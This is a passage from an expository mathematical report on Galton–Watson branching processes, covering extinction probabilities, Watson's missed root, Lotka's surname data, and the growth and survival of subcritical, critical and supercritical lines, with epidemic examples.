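With the geometric distribution, f(s) = (1 − r)/(1 − rs), and the equation f(s) = s has roots 1 and (1 − r)/r. The mean m is r/(1 − r), so the second root equals 1/m, which is the extinction probability when m is greater than one. The Auckland notes include an example with a mean of 3, in which a third of all lines die out.

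For the Poisson distribution, f(s) = e^(m(s−1)). Here it is convenient to work with the chance of survival, z = 1 − q, which satisfies

z = 1 − e^(−mz)

Repeated substitution gives z, which has no simple formula. At m = 1.5, starting from z = 1, the first four values are 0.777, 0.688, 0.644 and 0.619, which are the chances of surviving one, two, three and four generations. The values converge to 0.583.

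The chance that a line from one founder survives for ever is then:

| Mean m | All-or-two | Poisson | Geometric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.182 | 0.176 | 0.091 |
| 1.25 | 0.400 | 0.371 | 0.200 |
| 1.5 | 0.667 | 0.583 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.797 | 0.500 |

With Poisson offspring, the chance of survival is about 0.18 when the mean is 1.1, 0.58 when it is 1.5 and 0.80 when it is 2. If each individual instead has either no offspring or two, survival is certain at a mean of 2 because everyone then has exactly two offspring.

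The mean determines whether survival is possible, but not how likely it is. At a mean of 1.25, the survival chance is 0.5 in the running example and 0.2 under a geometric distribution. Extinction can be more likely in real populations than in any column of the table. Jagers reports that realistic patterns of human reproduction in historic times have a mean of 2 and an extinction probability of 0.75.

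### The root that Watson missed

Watson had most of these tools. He had the generating function, the composition rule and an example with a mean above one. In that example, a man's number of sons follows a binomial distribution. He has five chances of a son, each with probability 1/4, so the mean is 1.25 and

f(s) = ((3 + s)/4)⁵

For this family of distributions, Watson noticed that he could calculate each generation's extinctions from the previous generation's, using the rule q_(n+1) = f(q_n). Watson and Galton wrote that with a table of logarithms one could cover a great number of generations "in a very few minutes". According to Bacaër, Watson thought the shortcut worked only in the binomial case. He therefore calculated his first example, with chances of one third each, by expanding the full polynomials, although the shortcut works there too, and he made his arithmetic error in that calculation.

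Watson also saw that the proportion of extinct surnames must approach a number y that satisfies y = f(y). He found the solution y = 1 and looked for no others. But 1 is a solution for every offspring distribution, because the probabilities add up to one. In Watson's binomial example, the equation has a second solution at about 0.553, and the proportion of extinct surnames approaches this value.

Watson's own figures show 237 surnames in a thousand extinct after one generation, 477 after five and 533 after ten. In the tenth generation only six more disappeared, and each loss was about four fifths of the one before. Losses that shrink at that rate add up to about 20 more surnames over all later generations, bringing the total to 553. The remaining 447 survive forever.

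Two further arguments seem to have reassured Watson. He reasoned that the result "might have been anticipated", because a lost surname never comes back and every generation brings a further chance of loss. Both premises are true, but infinitely many chances of loss can add up to less than 1 if they shrink fast enough. In the running example, all the chances in the table's last column, continued for ever, add up to 1/2.

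The other argument deals with an apparent contradiction, since the number of men in this example grows without limit while all their surnames supposedly vanish. Watson and Galton replied that the proportion of surnames with any given positive number of bearers tends to zero, but that a vanishing proportion of an infinitely large number need not be zero. The first part is correct even when many surnames survive, because a surviving surname keeps gaining bearers and does not stay at any fixed number. But it does not follow that the proportion of surnames with at least one bearer tends to zero, and in this example it tends to 0.447.

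Watson's conclusion is correct in his equal-thirds example, because the equation (1 + s + s²)/3 = s simplifies to (s − 1)² = 0, whose only root is s = 1. Bacaër suggests that Candolle, who believed that every surname must go extinct, misled Watson about the general case. Galton also accepted the result, and wrote in his preface that the paper showed "how all surnames tend to disappear".

Jagers finds it strange that two such intelligent men believed this, especially as Watson had come second in his year in the Cambridge mathematics examinations. He finds it even stranger that the mistake stood for more than fifty years, when Bienaymé had already published the correct result. At least one reader, Pontus Fahlbeck, was uneasy. Fahlbeck, who published a study of the Swedish aristocracy in 1898, understood that a population can grow while many of its families die out. He could not reconcile this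 with Galton's claim that every family must die out, and concluded that mathematical necessity does not govern human affairs. The statistician Karl Pearson summarised Watson's work in 1924 without noticing the mistake.

In 1927 the British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane helped correct the mistake while studying whether a new mutation would spread or disappear. According to Bacaër, he proved that for a supercritical process with positive p0, the equation f(s) = s has exactly two roots in [0, 1], and that the smaller is the extinction probability. Haldane used an 1883 theorem by Gabriel Koenigs, which implies that repeatedly applying f from another starting point can approach a root only if the slope of f at that root is at most one. The slope at s = 1 is m, so when m is above one, that root cannot be the extinction probability.

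Two years later Agner Krarup Erlang, who worked for the Copenhagen Telephone Company, studied the same problem without knowing of the earlier work. He found both roots but apparently could not decide which was right, and put the question to the readers of a Danish mathematics journal. He died the same year. Steffensen answered the question in 1930 with the argument that textbooks still use, which shows that the rising sequence can never pass the smallest root. A British colleague told Steffensen about Galton and Watson only afterwards.

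### Lotka's American families

Watson had invented his figures because he had no statistics, but Alfred Lotka, an American demographer, used data on American men in the 1920s. Lotka is generally credited with the first use of the theory to calculate an extinction probability for a specific population (Hull, 2001, *A reconsideration of Lotka's extinction probability using a bisexual branching process*). He published the calculation in two papers in 1931.

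In the round figures that Allen uses, half of all men have no son, a fifth have one, and each further son is three fifths as likely as the one before:

p0 = 1/2 and p_k = (1/5)(3/5)^(k−1) for k = 1, 2, 3, …

The chances of two, three and four sons are thus 0.12, 0.072 and 0.043. The distribution is geometric except for p0, which is set separately so that the modeller can match the proportion of men without sons. In a plain geometric distribution, the other probabilities would determine p0. The mean is 1.25, as in the running example and Watson's binomial example, but the variance is 3.44, five times that of the running example.

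The generating function is

f(s) = 1/2 + s/(5 − 3s)

Setting the generating function equal to s and clearing the fraction gives 6s² − 11s + 5 = 0, or (6s − 5)(s − 1) = 0. The extinction probability is the smaller root, 5/6. Five out of six men can expect their male line to end, even though the number of men grows by a quarter every generation. This fits the warning in Lotka's chapter *Extinction of a Line of Descent* that a population's average rate of increase does not apply equally to the descendants who carry one man's surname.

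Lotka's choice of distribution has another advantage. Its generating function is one linear expression divided by another, and substituting such a fraction into itself gives a fraction of the same kind. The polynomials in Watson's method grow longer with each generation, but here the formula stays short for any n. The chance of extinction by generation n is

q_n = q(m^n − 1)/(m^n − q)

With m = 5/4 and q = 5/6, the formula gives a chance of extinction of 0.50, 0.64, 0.71, 0.75 and 0.77 by the first five generations and 0.82 by the tenth. Few other distributions allow such a formula, and researchers still use this one to approximate or bound results for other distributions. *Bounds for survival probabilities* (2025) describes work in population genetics by Götsch and Bürger, who assumed that a mutation's chance of surviving n generations is no higher than it would be under a suitably chosen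 distribution of this type.

Lotka's model counts only men and treats them as reproducing on their own. Using Lotka's data, Hull recalculated the extinction probability with a branching process that includes both sexes and obtained a somewhat higher figure.

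## How long lines last and how large they grow when the mean is one or less

When m is one or less, every line dies out, unless every individual has exactly one offspring. A line can still last for many generations and produce many individuals before it dies out. How long it lasts and how large it grows depend largely on how far m is below one or, if m is exactly one, mostly on the variance of the number of offspring.

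### How long a subcritical line lasts

The mean size of generation n is m^n, and this number also limits the chance that the line is still alive. A living generation has at least one member, so its mean size cannot be smaller than the chance that it has any members at all:

P(Z(n) > 0) ≤ m^n

At m = 0.5, fewer than 1% of lines reach generation 7. The upper bound m^n on the chance of survival to generation n first falls below 1% at generation 44 when m = 0.9, and at generation 459 when m = 0.99. With N founders, the chance that any line survives to generation n is at most N × m^n. For a thousand founders at m = 0.5, this chance is therefore below 1% by generation 17, compared with generation 7 for a single founder.

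The true chance of survival is usually well below m^n, because surviving lines tend to have more than one member. The exact relation is

m^n = P(Z(n) > 0) × average size of the surviving lines

Swapping the chances of dying and splitting in the running example gives a bacterium that dies with probability 1/2, stays as it is with probability 1/4 and splits with probability 1/4. The mean falls from 1.25 to 0.75, and the variance is still 0.6875.

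| Generation n | m^n | Chance of survival | Average size of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.500 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0.563 | 0.313 | 1.80 |
| 3 | 0.422 | 0.210 | 2.01 |
| 5 | 0.237 | 0.104 | 2.27 |
| 10 | 0.056 | 0.022 | 2.52 |

The ratio of the survival chance to m^n falls from 0.67 in the first generation to 0.40 in the tenth, and levels off at about 0.39. Andrei Kolmogorov proved in 1938 that this ratio has a positive limit whenever the offspring variance is finite. *On explicit form of the Kolmogorov constant* (2022) calls the limit the Kolmogorov constant, K. After many generations of a subcritical process, the chance of survival is therefore about K × m^n, and the surviving lines have about 1/K members on average. Lyons, Pemantle and Peres state in *Conceptual Proofs of L log L Criteria* that K is positive exactly when the sum of p_k × k log k is finite, which is true of all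 but extremely uneven offspring distributions.

For geometric offspring there is an exact formula, which Vatutin (2006), in *Modern Aspects of Branching Processes*, derives by repeated substitution:

P(Z(n) > 0) = m^n (1 − m) / (1 − m^(n+1))

Here K is 1 − m, so the upper bound m^n becomes a poor estimate as m approaches one. At m = 0.9, the bound on the share of lines that reach generation 20 is 12%, but the actual share is 1.4%.

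Balister adds up the upper limits on the chance of survival to each generation, and so shows that a subcritical line has living members in at most 1 + m + m² + … = 1/(1 − m) generations on average, counting the founder's. At m = 0.9 this bound is 10, while the true average with geometric offspring is 3.0.

### The sizes of subcritical lines that survive

In the table above, the average size of the surviving lines rises more and more slowly. Another Soviet mathematician, Akiva Yaglom, proved in 1947 that if m is below one, the whole distribution of their sizes approaches a limit, not just the average. For each k, the chance that a line still alive in generation n has k members approaches a fixed number as n grows. Yaglom assumed a finite variance, and others removed that assumption in 1967.

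In the example with m = 0.75, about 27% of long-surviving lines have one member, 34% have two, and the average is 2.6. If the number of offspring is geometric, the limiting distribution of sizes is also geometric, and the chance of k members is (1 − m)m^(k−1) for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. At m = 0.9 the average is ten members, although one is still the most common size.

Let g(s) be the generating function of this stable distribution. Méléard and Villemonais (2011), in *Quasi-stationary distributions and population processes*, prove that it satisfies

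g(f(s)) = m g(s) + 1 − m

Setting s = 0 gives the rate at which surviving lines die out. A surviving line has at least one member, so g(0) = 0 and the equation becomes g(p0) = 1 − m. Here g(p0) is the chance that every member of such a line leaves no offspring. Once the sizes have settled, a fraction 1 − m of the surviving lines therefore ends in each generation, however long they have already lasted. Demographers call a similar pattern a mortality plateau, where the risk of death stops rising with age.

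Few lines may last long enough to show the stable distribution. Méléard and Villemonais point out that this depends on whether the sizes settle faster than the lines die out. At m = 0.9 with geometric offspring, the surviving lines average 8.9 members in generation 20, close to the limit of ten, but by then about 99 lines in 100 have died out.

No stable distribution exists when m is one or more, because the surviving lines keep growing without limit, as *A low-rank technique for computing the quasi-stationary distribution of subcritical Galton-Watson processes* (2019) explains.

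### Total progeny below the threshold

The *total progeny* of a line is the number of individuals ever born in it, including the founder. Its mean is the sum of the mean generation sizes:

1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1/(1 − m)

We can also find the mean total progeny, M, by splitting the line at the founder. The founder counts as one individual and has an average of m offspring, each of which contributes M individuals on average. So M = 1 + mM, which gives M = 1/(1 − m) when m < 1.

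| Mean m | Mean total progeny | Standard deviation (Poisson) | Lines with only the founder (Poisson) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 61% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 30 | 41% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 995 | 37% |

A process with m below one can therefore produce many times more individuals than it started with. A hundred founders at m = 0.99 lead to 10,000 individuals on average, although all hundred lines are certain to end. In Noonan's subcritical neutron chain, where m is 2.5 × 0.3 = 0.75, each initial neutron leads to an average of four in all, and so does each neutron that later enters from outside.

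When m is just below one, the mean total progeny is very sensitive to it. Raising m from 0.50 to 0.51 increases the mean total progeny from 2 to about 2.04, but raising m from 0.98 to 0.99 doubles it from 50 to 100. An error of only 0.01 in an estimate of m can therefore ruin a forecast when m is close to one.

The standard deviations in the table show how little the mean tells us about a single line. For Poisson offspring, the total progeny follows the *Borel distribution*, named after the French mathematician Émile Borel:

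P(total progeny = k) = e^(−mk) (mk)^(k−1) / k!

To derive it, put the individuals in a queue and let them reproduce one at a time, with new offspring joining at the back. The line has exactly k members if the queue first becomes empty after the k-th individual has reproduced. For that to happen, the k individuals must have k − 1 offspring between them. The sum of k independent Poisson numbers with mean m is a Poisson number with mean mk, so the chance of this is

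e^(−mk) (mk)^(k−1) / (k−1)!

This counts some sequences in which the queue becomes empty too soon. The eight bacteria in the line at the start of the report had 2, 1, 2, 0, 2, 0, 0 and 0 offspring. If we move the first number to the end, we get 1, 2, 0, 2, 0, 0, 0, 2, and the queue is empty after six individuals. Of the eight sequences we can make by repeating this move, only the original keeps the queue going until the eighth individual. In general, exactly one of the k sequences keeps the queue going until the kth individual, so we divide by k, which turns the (k−1)! in the denominator into k!. The argument works for other offspring distributions too, with a different formula for the chance of k − 1 offspring in total.

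Under the Borel distribution with m = 0.9, 83% of lines have ten members or fewer, including the founder. Only 1.7% have more than a hundred, but these lines contain about a third of all individuals. Someone who observes a few dozen lines could easily miss all the large ones and badly underestimate the average size.

### When the mean is exactly one

At m = 1 the limit m^n equals 1 in every generation, so it gives no information about survival. We need a closer look at the generating function near s = 1. Write x for the chance that a line survives n generations. When x is small and σ² is finite, the rule q_(n+1) = f(q_n) gives approximately

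chance of surviving n + 1 generations = x − σ²x²/2

The first term is the average number of the founder's offspring whose lines last another n generations. The second corrects for founders with two or more such offspring, which the first term counts more than once. Taking reciprocals gives

1/(x − σ²x²/2) ≈ 1/x + σ²/2

The reciprocal of the survival chance therefore grows by about σ²/2 per generation. After many generations it is about σ²n/2, so

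P(Z(n) > 0) ≈ 2/(σ²n)

This is Kolmogorov's estimate, from the same 1938 paper. It explains Bienaymé's figure for men who have two sons or none with equal chances. The variance there is 1, so the estimate for the 35th generation is 2/35, or 5.7 families in a hundred, compared with Bienaymé's five. A critical line's chance of survival falls only about tenfold when the number of generations increases tenfold, which is much slower than the fall for a subcritical line.

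The average size of a generation, counting extinct lines as zero, is still one, so the average size of the surviving lines is the reciprocal of the survival chance, about σ²n/2. When the variance is larger, fewer lines survive, but the survivors are larger on average.

Lyons and colleagues explain where σ²n/2 comes from by using the family tree of a line that is alive in generation n. With siblings drawn side by side, they follow the path from the founder to the leftmost member of generation n. Siblings to the left of the path have no descendants in that generation, because otherwise the path would go through them. The ancestors on the path tend to come from large families, since a larger family has more chances of lasting. On average, an ancestor far back on the path has about σ²/2 siblings to its right. Each of these siblings starts an ordinary critical line, which contributes one member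 to generation n on average. Over n generations, these contributions give generation n an average size of about σ²n/2.

Yaglom also showed that the sizes of surviving lines, divided by n, approach an exponential distribution with mean σ²/2 as n grows. About 37% of surviving lines are therefore larger than average, and about 5% are more than three times the average. Kolmogorov and Yaglom had assumed a finite third moment (the average of the cube of the offspring number). Harry Kesten, Peter Ney and Frank Spitzer showed in 1966 that a finite variance is enough, and Bhattacharya and Waymire name the combined result after all five mathematicians.

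### A hundred generations with a mean of one

With Poisson offspring and m = 1, the variance is also 1, so the estimates for generation 100 are a survival chance of 2/100, or 2%, and an average of 50 members per surviving line. The exact rule replaces the survival chance x with 1 − e^(−x) in each generation. A hundred steps from x = 1 give 1.94% and an average of 51.7. Cardona-Tobón, Jaramillo and Palau (2023), in *Rates on Yaglom's limit for Galton-Watson processes in a varying environment*, state that the error in the survival estimate is at most of order log(n)/n² if the third moment is finite, so the estimate improves quickly as n grows.

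Suppose 10,000 founders each start such a line. By generation 100, about 9,806 lines have died out and the other 194 have about 10,000 members between them, so the average is still one per founder. By generation 1,000, only about 20 lines are left, averaging roughly 500 members each. With any fixed number of founders, every line eventually dies out. The mean stays at one because it averages over all possible outcomes, including very large populations that have become very unlikely.

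At m = 1, every line has a finite total progeny, but the mean total progeny is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite. For Poisson offspring, the Borel distribution gives a chance of about 0.8/√k that a line has more than k members. About 8% of lines have more than a hundred members, 0.8% more than ten thousand and 0.08% more than a million. Each time the size rises a hundredfold, the chance falls only tenfold, so larger lines add more to the mean than smaller ones do. Because there is no largest possible size, these contributions grow without limit. The average total progeny in a sample of critical lines therefore tends to keep rising as more lines are recorded.

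The mean time to extinction is also infinite, but this matters much less in practice. The mean number of generations a line is alive is the sum of its chances of surviving to each generation, and a sum of terms like 2/n grows without limit, but very slowly. In the first hundred generations (0 to 99), a critical line with Poisson offspring is alive for 8.1 generations on average. Over the first thousand, the average is between four and five generations higher.

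### Why short records look alike on both sides of one

Extinction is certain at a mean of 0.98 but not at 1.02, yet the difference takes a long time to show. With geometric offspring, Vatutin's formula gives these chances of survival:

| Generation | m = 0.98 | m = 1 | m = 1.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.2% | 9.1% | 10.0% |
| 50 | 1.1% | 2.0% | 3.1% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 1.0% | 2.3% |
| 500 | 0.0001% | 0.2% | 2.0% |

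After ten generations, about nine in ten lines have died out in every column. The chances of survival differ by a large factor only after about 50 generations, which is 1 divided by the difference between m and one.

Bürger (2025), in *Bounds for survival probabilities in supercritical Galton-Watson processes*, gives a formula for how long the survival chance takes to approach its final value. For geometric offspring, the chance comes within 10% of that value after 10 generations when the mean is 1.25, but only after 121 generations when the mean is 1.02. Until then, many of the lines still alive at a mean of 1.02 will later die out.

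Counting offspring directly is a better way to estimate m, but with Poisson offspring and m close to one, an observer needs about 10,000 parents to reduce two standard errors to 0.02. Such a line has about ten parents on average in its first ten generations, so the observer would have to follow roughly a thousand lines, including those that die out at once.

A single large line is also weak evidence that m is above one. With Poisson offspring, the chance that one founder's line grows to more than 150 members in total is 4.8% at m = 0.98 and 8.5% at m = 1.02. If both values seemed equally likely beforehand, seeing one such line would raise the probability of m = 1.02 only from 50% to 64%. The evidence is weaker still if the observer watched many lines and reported only the largest.

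Epidemiologists met this problem during the 2015 outbreak in South Korea of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a coronavirus disease. Kucharski and Althaus (2015), in *The role of superspreading in Middle East respiratory syndrome coronavirus (MERS-CoV) transmission*, used the sizes of clusters of cases to estimate how unevenly people pass on the virus. They concluded that the basic reproduction number was probably below one overall, but that clusters of more than 150 cases could still be expected occasionally. The review *Middle East Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus Transmission* cites estimates of the reproduction number of 8.1 for the South Korean outbreak and 0.45 for Saudi Arabia overall. Chance may not explain the whole gap, since transmission also depends on local conditions, but 8.1 is a poor guide to the disease in general.

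Estimates from finished outbreaks can mislead in the other direction. The review notes that most estimates made across several areas or at the end of an outbreak are below one. As in any line that has died out, dividing offspring by parents in a finished outbreak gives a figure below one, whatever the true m. For many finished clusters with one founder each, the result is

estimated m = 1 − 1/(average cluster size)

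For example, an average of ten cases per cluster gives an estimated mean number of offspring of 0.9. This estimate is sound if the process is subcritical and the record includes all clusters, even those with a single case. But it can never exceed one, so it cannot show that the process is subcritical.

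## How surviving lines grow when the mean is above one

A supercritical line either dies out or grows without limit. Balister shows that it cannot keep returning to the same size forever. Whenever a line in the running example has three members, there is a 1 in 64 chance that none of them has offspring and the line ends. The chance that it keeps returning to size three forever is therefore zero, and the same argument works for every other size. A line that survives must eventually leave each size for good.

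### Dividing each generation by its mean

To see how fast surviving lines grow, we compare the size of each generation with its mean, m^n:

W(n) = Z(n) / m^n

Suppose generation n has k members. The next generation then has mk members on average, and dividing by m^(n+1) gives k/m^n, which is W(n). So W(n) can move up or down at each step, but its average change is zero, whatever happened in earlier generations. Such a sequence is called a martingale. By a standard theorem, a martingale that never falls below zero converges to a finite limit with probability one. Abraham and Delmas (2015), in *An introduction to Galton-Watson trees and their local limits*, apply this theorem to W(n), whose limit is the random number W.

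If the offspring variance is finite, we can watch W(n) settle. The step from W(n) to W(n+1) has variance σ²/m^(n+2). In the running example this is 0.44 for the first step, and each later step has four fifths of the variance of the one before. The variances of a martingale's steps add up, so the total is 0.44/(1 − 0.8) = 2.2. In general,

variance of W = σ² / (m² − m)

which is the formula in the lecture notes *Branching Processes I*.

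When W is positive, Z(n) is close to W × m^n for large n. All such lines eventually grow by the same factor m per generation and differ only in the multiplier W.

### How early luck becomes permanent

Most of the random variation in W arises in the early generations. The variance of W(n) is a fraction 1 − m^(−n) of the variance of W, which in the running example is 20% after one generation, 67% after five and 89% after ten. Later generations add less because chance differences average out over more individuals. If a line has k members now, the standard deviation of its future multiplier is √(2.2/k) times its expected value, which is 148% for a single founder, 23% for 40 members and 5% for a thousand.

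Suppose one line has 5 members in generation 10 and another has 40. The mean size in that generation is 9.3, so their expected values of W are 0.54 and 4.3. From then on both lines grow by 25% per generation on average, so their expected sizes stay in the ratio of one to eight. The larger line in effect has a head start of about nine generations, since 1.25⁹ is about 7.5.

The same thing happens at the start of an outbreak, when there are few cases. Czuppon, Schertzer and colleagues (2021) note in *The stochastic dynamics of early epidemics* that chance can substantially change an epidemic's early course. Two outbreaks of the same disease can therefore reach a thousand cases weeks apart even if the disease spreads the same way in both.

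### The Kesten–Stigum theorem

So far nothing rules out W being zero in a line that survives. The line would then grow more slowly than any fixed multiple of m^n. To find out when this can happen, we split the line at the founder, as in the extinction calculation. Each of the founder's offspring starts a line with its own limit, and

W = (W₁ + W₂ + … + W_Z(1)) / m

The left side is zero only if every term on the right is zero. The chance that W = 0 is therefore a solution of f(s) = s, so it is either q or 1. Lyons and colleagues state in their proof that, apart from exceptions of probability zero, W is either positive in all surviving lines or zero in every line.

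Harry Kesten and Bernt Stigum showed in 1966 which of the two applies. Write X for the number of offspring of one individual and E for an average. If m is finite and greater than one, the following three statements are either all true or all false:

1. P(W = 0) = q
2. E[W] = 1
3. E[X log X] = p2 × 2 log 2 + p3 × 3 log 3 + … is finite

Surviving lines grow like a positive multiple of m^n exactly when the average of X log X is finite. The same condition determines whether the Kolmogorov constant of a subcritical process is positive. The theorem also holds when there are finitely many types of individual with different offspring distributions, and *Strong law of large numbers and L log L condition* (2025) credits that version to Kesten and Stigum too.

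This mild condition holds whenever there is a largest possible number of offspring. Wu states the theorem's conclusion for any offspring distribution with a finite variance. In the running example, the sum is 1/2 × 2 log 2, or about 0.69.

### When the condition fails

The condition fails only when very large families are common enough to make the sum infinite but rare enough to keep the mean finite. One example is a distribution in which p_k is proportional to 1/(k log k)² for large k. When the condition fails, W(n) still averages exactly one in every generation, but it tends to zero in every line, including those that survive. The average stays at one because W(n) is enormous in a shrinking share of lines.

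An exercise in the lecture notes *Classical limit theorems* shows where X log X comes from. When a line has roughly m^n members, a single parent with more than m^n offspring would at least double the population. Such families are so rare that a given line eventually stops having them. Its growth factor in generation n is then typically a little less than m, because m includes the contribution of families larger than m^n, which no longer occur.

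These shortfalls add up to about E[X log X] / log m, because a family of size k is larger than m^n in about log k / log m generations. If this total is finite, the line loses only a fixed proportion of its growth, but if it is infinite, the losses eventually bring W(n) down to zero.

Surviving lines still grow almost exponentially in that case. The Heyde–Seneta theorem, also in the notes, gives a different sequence of divisors. In every surviving line, the population size divided by these numbers converges to a positive limit. *Supercritical Superprocesses* (2017) calls the search for such a sequence the Seneta–Heyde norming problem. The ratio of successive divisors approaches m, so with m = 1.25 a surviving line eventually outgrows 1.24^n, though it does not outgrow every multiple of 1.25^n.

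According to the notes, if the mean stays the same, a greater chance of huge families must come with more individuals who have no offspring. This makes extinction more likely, and if E[X log X] is infinite, the surviving lines also grow more slowly.

### Averages over all lines and over surviving lines

As in the subcritical case, we get the average size of the living lines by dividing m^n by the share of lines that are still alive. For the running example this gives:

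| Generation | Average over all lines | Share alive | Average over living lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.1 | 55.2% | 5.5 |
| 10 | 9.3 | 51.1% | 18.2 |
| 20 | 87 | 50.1% | 173 |
| 40 | 7,523 | 50.0% | 15,046 |

At generation 20, the average size is about 87 over all lines and about 173 over living ones, because about half the lines have died out. The ratio of the second average to the first approaches 1/(1 − q), which is 2 here. Similarly, W averages 1 over all lines but 2 over half of them, because it is 0 for the other half.

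Both averages grow by the same factor in the long run. To explain this, Balister colours individuals red if their own lines last for ever and blue if they end. In the running example, a red individual has one red offspring with probability 3/4 and two with probability 1/4, so the mean number of red offspring is also 1.25. Abraham and Delmas prove that the two means are equal in general. At generation 20, a surviving line has about 87 red members on average, and the rest are blue.

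At generation 20, half the lines are extinct, about 16% have between 1 and 87 members, and only about 34% have more, so the overall mean of 87 is not a typical outcome. Half of the living lines have fewer than about 140 members, but a few very large lines raise the average among living lines to 173.

The gap is wider for Lotka's American families, although the mean number of offspring is again 1.25. At generation 20 the average over all lines is still 87, but only 17% of lines are alive, and those average 515 members. About 14% of all lines are larger than the overall mean. For this type of offspring distribution, W has an exponential distribution among the surviving lines, so about 63% of them end up below the survivors' average.

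The overall mean forecasts the total well when there are many founders. In the running example, a thousand founders lead to about 87,000 members at generation 20, with a standard deviation of about 4,000. For a single line known to have survived, the right average is 173. Estimating m from surviving lines alone gives too high a value, since growing from 1 to 173 in 20 generations takes a factor of 1.29 per generation instead of 1.25.

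### From generations to calendar time

If every generation takes the same time T, a period t contains t/T generations, and the mean size after that time is m^(t/T). We can write this as e^(rt), where

r = ln m / T

is the growth rate per unit of time. The doubling time is ln 2 / r. With m = 1.25, the population doubles every 3.1 generations, which is about three days if a generation takes a day and about three weeks if it takes a week. Epidemiologists often use the formula in the form R0 = e^(rT), as *Scenario-driven shifts in future Usutu and West Nile virus outbreak characteristics* does for two viruses in the Netherlands.

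A population with a smaller m can therefore grow faster than one with a larger m. Suppose infection A has a mean of 2 and a generation time of ten days, while infection B has a mean of 1.25 and a generation time of two days. The growth rates are 0.069 per day for A and 0.112 for B. Even if A starts with 100 new cases and B with only 10, B overtakes it within two months:

| Day | Mean new cases, A (m = 2) | Mean new cases, B (m = 1.25) |
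|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 20 | 400 | 93 |
| 40 | 1,600 | 867 |
| 60 | 6,400 | 8,078 |
| 100 | 102,400 | 700,649 |

A shorter generation time does not affect the chance of survival, which depends only on the offspring distribution. With Poisson offspring, a line from a single founder survives with probability 0.80 for A and 0.37 for B. B grows faster if it survives, but a line from a single case of B is much more likely to die out.

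In real populations, the time between a parent's birth and an offspring's birth varies. The growth rate r, which demographers call the Malthusian parameter, then solves

m × average of e^(−rA) = 1

where A is the age of the parent when an offspring is born. If A is always T, this reduces to r = ln m / T. Wallinga and Lipsitch (2006), in *How generation intervals shape the relationship between growth rates and reproductive numbers*, show that variation in A speeds up growth when m and the average age stay the same. Offspring that arrive early start reproducing sooner, and this more than makes up for those that arrive late.

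As a result, we cannot work out m from a growth rate unless we know how the generation times are distributed. Wallinga and Lipsitch use the example of the 1918 influenza pandemic. Cases in American cities grew at a rate of 0.20 per day, and the average time from one case to the next in a chain of infection was 2.85 days. Assuming equal intervals gives a reproduction number of 1.77, and the intervals observed in Japanese households give 1.73. A standard epidemic model, which implicitly assumes that intervals vary much more, gives 1.57.

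The discrepancy can be far larger when the population grows a lot within one generation. For hepatitis C, with a growth rate of 0.096 per year and a generation time of about 20 years, the estimate of m is 6.8 if all generation intervals are equal and 2.9 under the standard model's assumption. All these estimates are above one because a positive growth rate always means that m is greater than one. *Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?* likewise finds that the link between the growth rate and the reproduction number depends strongly on the assumed distribution of generation times.

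### Exponential growth has a constant rate

A supercritical population grows exponentially at a steady long-run percentage rate, although in everyday speech "exponential" often means faster and faster. In the running example, an average surviving line gains about 43 members between generations 20 and 21 and about 3,760 between generations 40 and 41. Both gains are 25%, and the doubling time is the same at generation 40 as at generation 20. On a logarithmic scale, the size of a surviving line approaches a straight line with slope ln m, and W affects only the height of that straight line.

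For the growth rate to keep rising, m must rise or the generation time must fall. Suppose m stays at 1.25, the first generation takes a year, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The times add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 years. Infinitely many generations would fit into those 10 years, and the mean size would exceed any given limit before they ended. In a Galton–Watson process with a fixed generation time, the growth rate cannot keep rising, because the offspring distribution, and therefore m, never changes.

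## Why a supercritical process can still die out early

In the running example, half of all lines die out, most of them within a few generations, instead of settling into growth of 25% per generation. A mean above one does little to prevent early extinction, because a line with only a few members can lose them all by chance.

A line of k members ends in the next generation if none of them has offspring. In the running example this has probability (1/4)^k, which is 1 in 4 for a single bacterium but less than one in a million for ten. A line can also shrink over several generations before it ends. Each member starts an independent line that dies out with probability q, so the chance that a population of k members ever dies out is q^k:

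| Members now | Chance of dying out eventually |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 5 | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 20 | 0.0001% |

Random variation can outweigh the average gain when the population is small. In one generation, a population of k grows by k(m − 1) on average, with a standard deviation of σ√k. The two are equal when k is σ²/(m − 1)², which is 11 in the running example. There, a population of four gains one member on average, with a standard deviation of 1.7, so it often shrinks. A population of 1,000 gains 250 on average, with a standard deviation of 26, so a loss in any one generation is practically impossible.

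### When the failures happen

In the running example, 39.5% of all lines have died out by generation 3. Since only 50% ever die out, 79% of all extinctions happen within the first three generations.

| Generation | Share of all extinctions so far | Chance that a living line will still die out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 33% |
| 2 | 69% | 24% |
| 3 | 79% | 17% |
| 5 | 90% | 9% |
| 10 | 98% | 2% |

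The last column falls because lines that have lasted longer tend to be larger, not because they are older. A line with only one member at generation 10 has the same even chance of dying out as a new founder.

Extinction takes longer when m is closer to one. With Poisson offspring and a mean of 1.1, 69% of extinctions happen within three generations and 9% happen after the tenth, compared with 2% after the tenth in the running example.

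### Lines that die out behave like a subcritical process

Suppose we look only at the lines that die out. The chance that a founder has k offspring and that all their lines end is p_k q^k. Dividing by q, the chance that a line ends at all, gives the offspring distribution of founders whose lines die out:

p′_k = p_k q^(k−1)

In the running example, such a founder has no offspring with probability (1/4)/(1/2) = 1/2, one with probability 1/4 and two with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The mean number of offspring is 0.75. This is the same subcritical process we got earlier by swapping the chances of dying and splitting.

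Roch proves that the match holds for the whole family tree, not just the founder. Under the new probabilities, an individual with x offspring multiplies the probability of the tree by q^(x−1). A tree of t individuals has t − 1 offspring in total, so the exponents add up to (t − 1) − t = −1. Every finite tree therefore has its original probability divided by q. The line of eight bacteria that introduced the running example had a probability of 1 in 8,192. Among lines that die out, its probability is 1 in 4,096, and multiplying the eight new probabilities gives the same answer.

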